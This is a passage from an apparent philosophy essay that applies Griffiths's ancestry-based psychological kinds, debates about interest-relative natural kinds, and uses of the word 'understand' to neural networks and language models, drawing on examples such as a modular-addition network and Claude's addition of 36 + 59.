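Griffiths thinks the best psychological kinds are defined by ancestry. Biologists call two traits homologous if they descend from the same ancestral trait, and analogous if they evolved separately for the same role. Bat and bird wings are analogous as wings, because the two groups evolved flight independently, but homologous as forelimbs.

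He argues that homologies are deeper similarities than analogies. Two wings that evolved separately obey the same aerodynamics, but their structures differ more and more as one looks closer. Homologous traits look more alike on closer inspection. A chimpanzee's threat display looks unlike human anger until one examines which facial muscles move and in what order. Psychologists want to know the mechanisms behind behaviour, so they should prefer categories whose members share mechanisms.

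Griffiths connects this with Marr's levels. If two unrelated animals both watch for predators, we can predict that each will become more or less vigilant as the consequences of a mistake change, but not how either brain does the calculation. Fear in people and chimpanzees is homologous, so he expects the two to use very similar computations and even more similar brain structures. Much of what neuroscientists know about human fear comes from studying rats. Fear in an octopus may share little with ours except its function.

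Griffiths's claim is about which categories suit psychology, and he accepts that different ones suit other sciences. For example, a theory of how animals should search for food applies to birds, mammals and snakes, and evidence for it in one group supports it in the others. He also admits that inferences from ancestry can fail, but argues that they are a more reliable guide to mechanisms than inferences from function.

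No AI system shares a biological ancestor with people, so on this view the adding network's addition is at most analogous to ours. Systems trained on human text are harder to classify, because they inherit something from people. Homology supports so many projections because offspring resemble their parents in almost every respect, inside and out. Text passes on much less, the same amount that Resnik's aliens would have inherited. Text records what people wrote, including their explanations and many of their mistakes, but hardly anything about how their brains produced it.

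If so, language models should share the human features that writing records more than those it leaves out. Researchers found that Claude explained 36 + 59 using the method taught in school but calculated the sum differently, which fits this expectation. Hu and colleagues' small models provide a rougher test. By imitating a larger model's reasoning text, they learned to write at length but not to track human response times as well as the larger model did.

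One can also trace the ancestry of a method instead of a whole system. Pupils learn column addition from teachers, who learned it from their own teachers, and a language model can learn it from worked examples in text. When Claude writes out the carries and relies on them, its method and the pupil's descend from the same source. This stretches Griffiths's idea beyond biology, but it gives the right result, because common descent gives us reason to expect the same written steps but not the same process producing them. A model inherits much more when engineers make it by training an existing one further. It starts with all the old model's weights, so many findings about the old model should hold for the new one.

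Ancestry is most useful when researchers can't examine the mechanisms directly. They can check whether a small network uses waves. Separately trained networks often also come to use them, although none inherits its weights from another. Their shared design and training play part of the role that ancestry plays in animals.

### Does this make kinds too cheap?

If how we should sort systems depends on the purpose, any grouping might count as a kind if someone has a use for it. Griffiths's weakest standard adds to this worry, because it requires only that a category support better-than-chance predictions, and he says that very many categories do. For example, the networks trained on one particular computer would probably qualify, since the same researchers are likely to have trained them on similar tasks.

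The usual reply is that our interests determine which question we ask but not its answer. The adding network takes the same number of steps for every sum, even if a teacher hopes it will slow down on larger numbers so that it can stand in for a pupil. Removing one of its frequencies harms its performance, whether or not the investigator is interested in damage. Khalidi can therefore call himself a "(pluralist) realist", as he does in *Marr’s Levels and Ontology*.

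This reply is a better defense of the projections than of the kinds. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that which mechanisms define a kind unavoidably depends partly on human conventions. For example, researchers dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two. How they settle this affects the number of kinds but not what each network will do.

In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2015) proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve a wide range of agents with different aims and abilities, not just us. This gives us a way to rank categories while accepting that interests matter. "Adder" does fairly well because anyone who needs sums can use it. "Trigonometric adder" is useful to fewer people, though they could include an engineer repairing a network, a researcher predicting its errors and a teacher deciding whether it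 resembles a pupil. Few people would have any use for "networks trained on a Tuesday". This pluralism still allows many kinds, but some are much better than others.

### What "understanding" names

Millière and Buckner point out that much of the argument about whether AI systems understand things comes from different uses of the word "understand". In one use, it names an achievement. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) urges researchers to accept that the models have done so. Futrell and Mahowald agree, and say that after long, coherent conversations with the leading models, it is hard to maintain that the models don't understand language at all, though they may understand it differently from people. In the other use, a system must also reach its answers in the right sort of way, which is why Block denies that his lookup machine is intelligent.

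The inferences people draw from the word "understands" suggest an answer between these two. A teacher who says that a pupil understands modular addition expects more than correct answers to the sums the class has practised. The pupil should also cope with a new modulus, notice that 113 can't be an answer modulo 113, and explain why 126 becomes 13. The teacher can test all these achievements without knowing how the pupil produces them.

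No test covers every case, though, so the teacher also relies on some idea of the pupil's method. The teacher would probably take the claim back after learning that the pupil had memorised the answers, because memorised answers for one modulus give no reason to expect success with another. The method therefore matters as evidence of how the pupil would do on other problems, but it needn't be a particular algorithm, since a pupil who used a mental abacus could pass all the same tests.

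By this standard, the adding network understands very little about modular addition, because although it has a general method for its 12,769 sums, it can't take a new modulus or explain anything. A large language model can do both, so it has a much better claim to understand addition.

But calling it understanding can still mislead people, because when a pupil adds correctly and explains carrying well, we usually infer that the pupil carries. That inference fails when Claude adds 36 + 59, because Claude gets the right answer and explains carrying but doesn't carry. Futrell and Mahowald make a similar point about grammar, where a model may use one system to answer questions about sentences and a different one to produce them.
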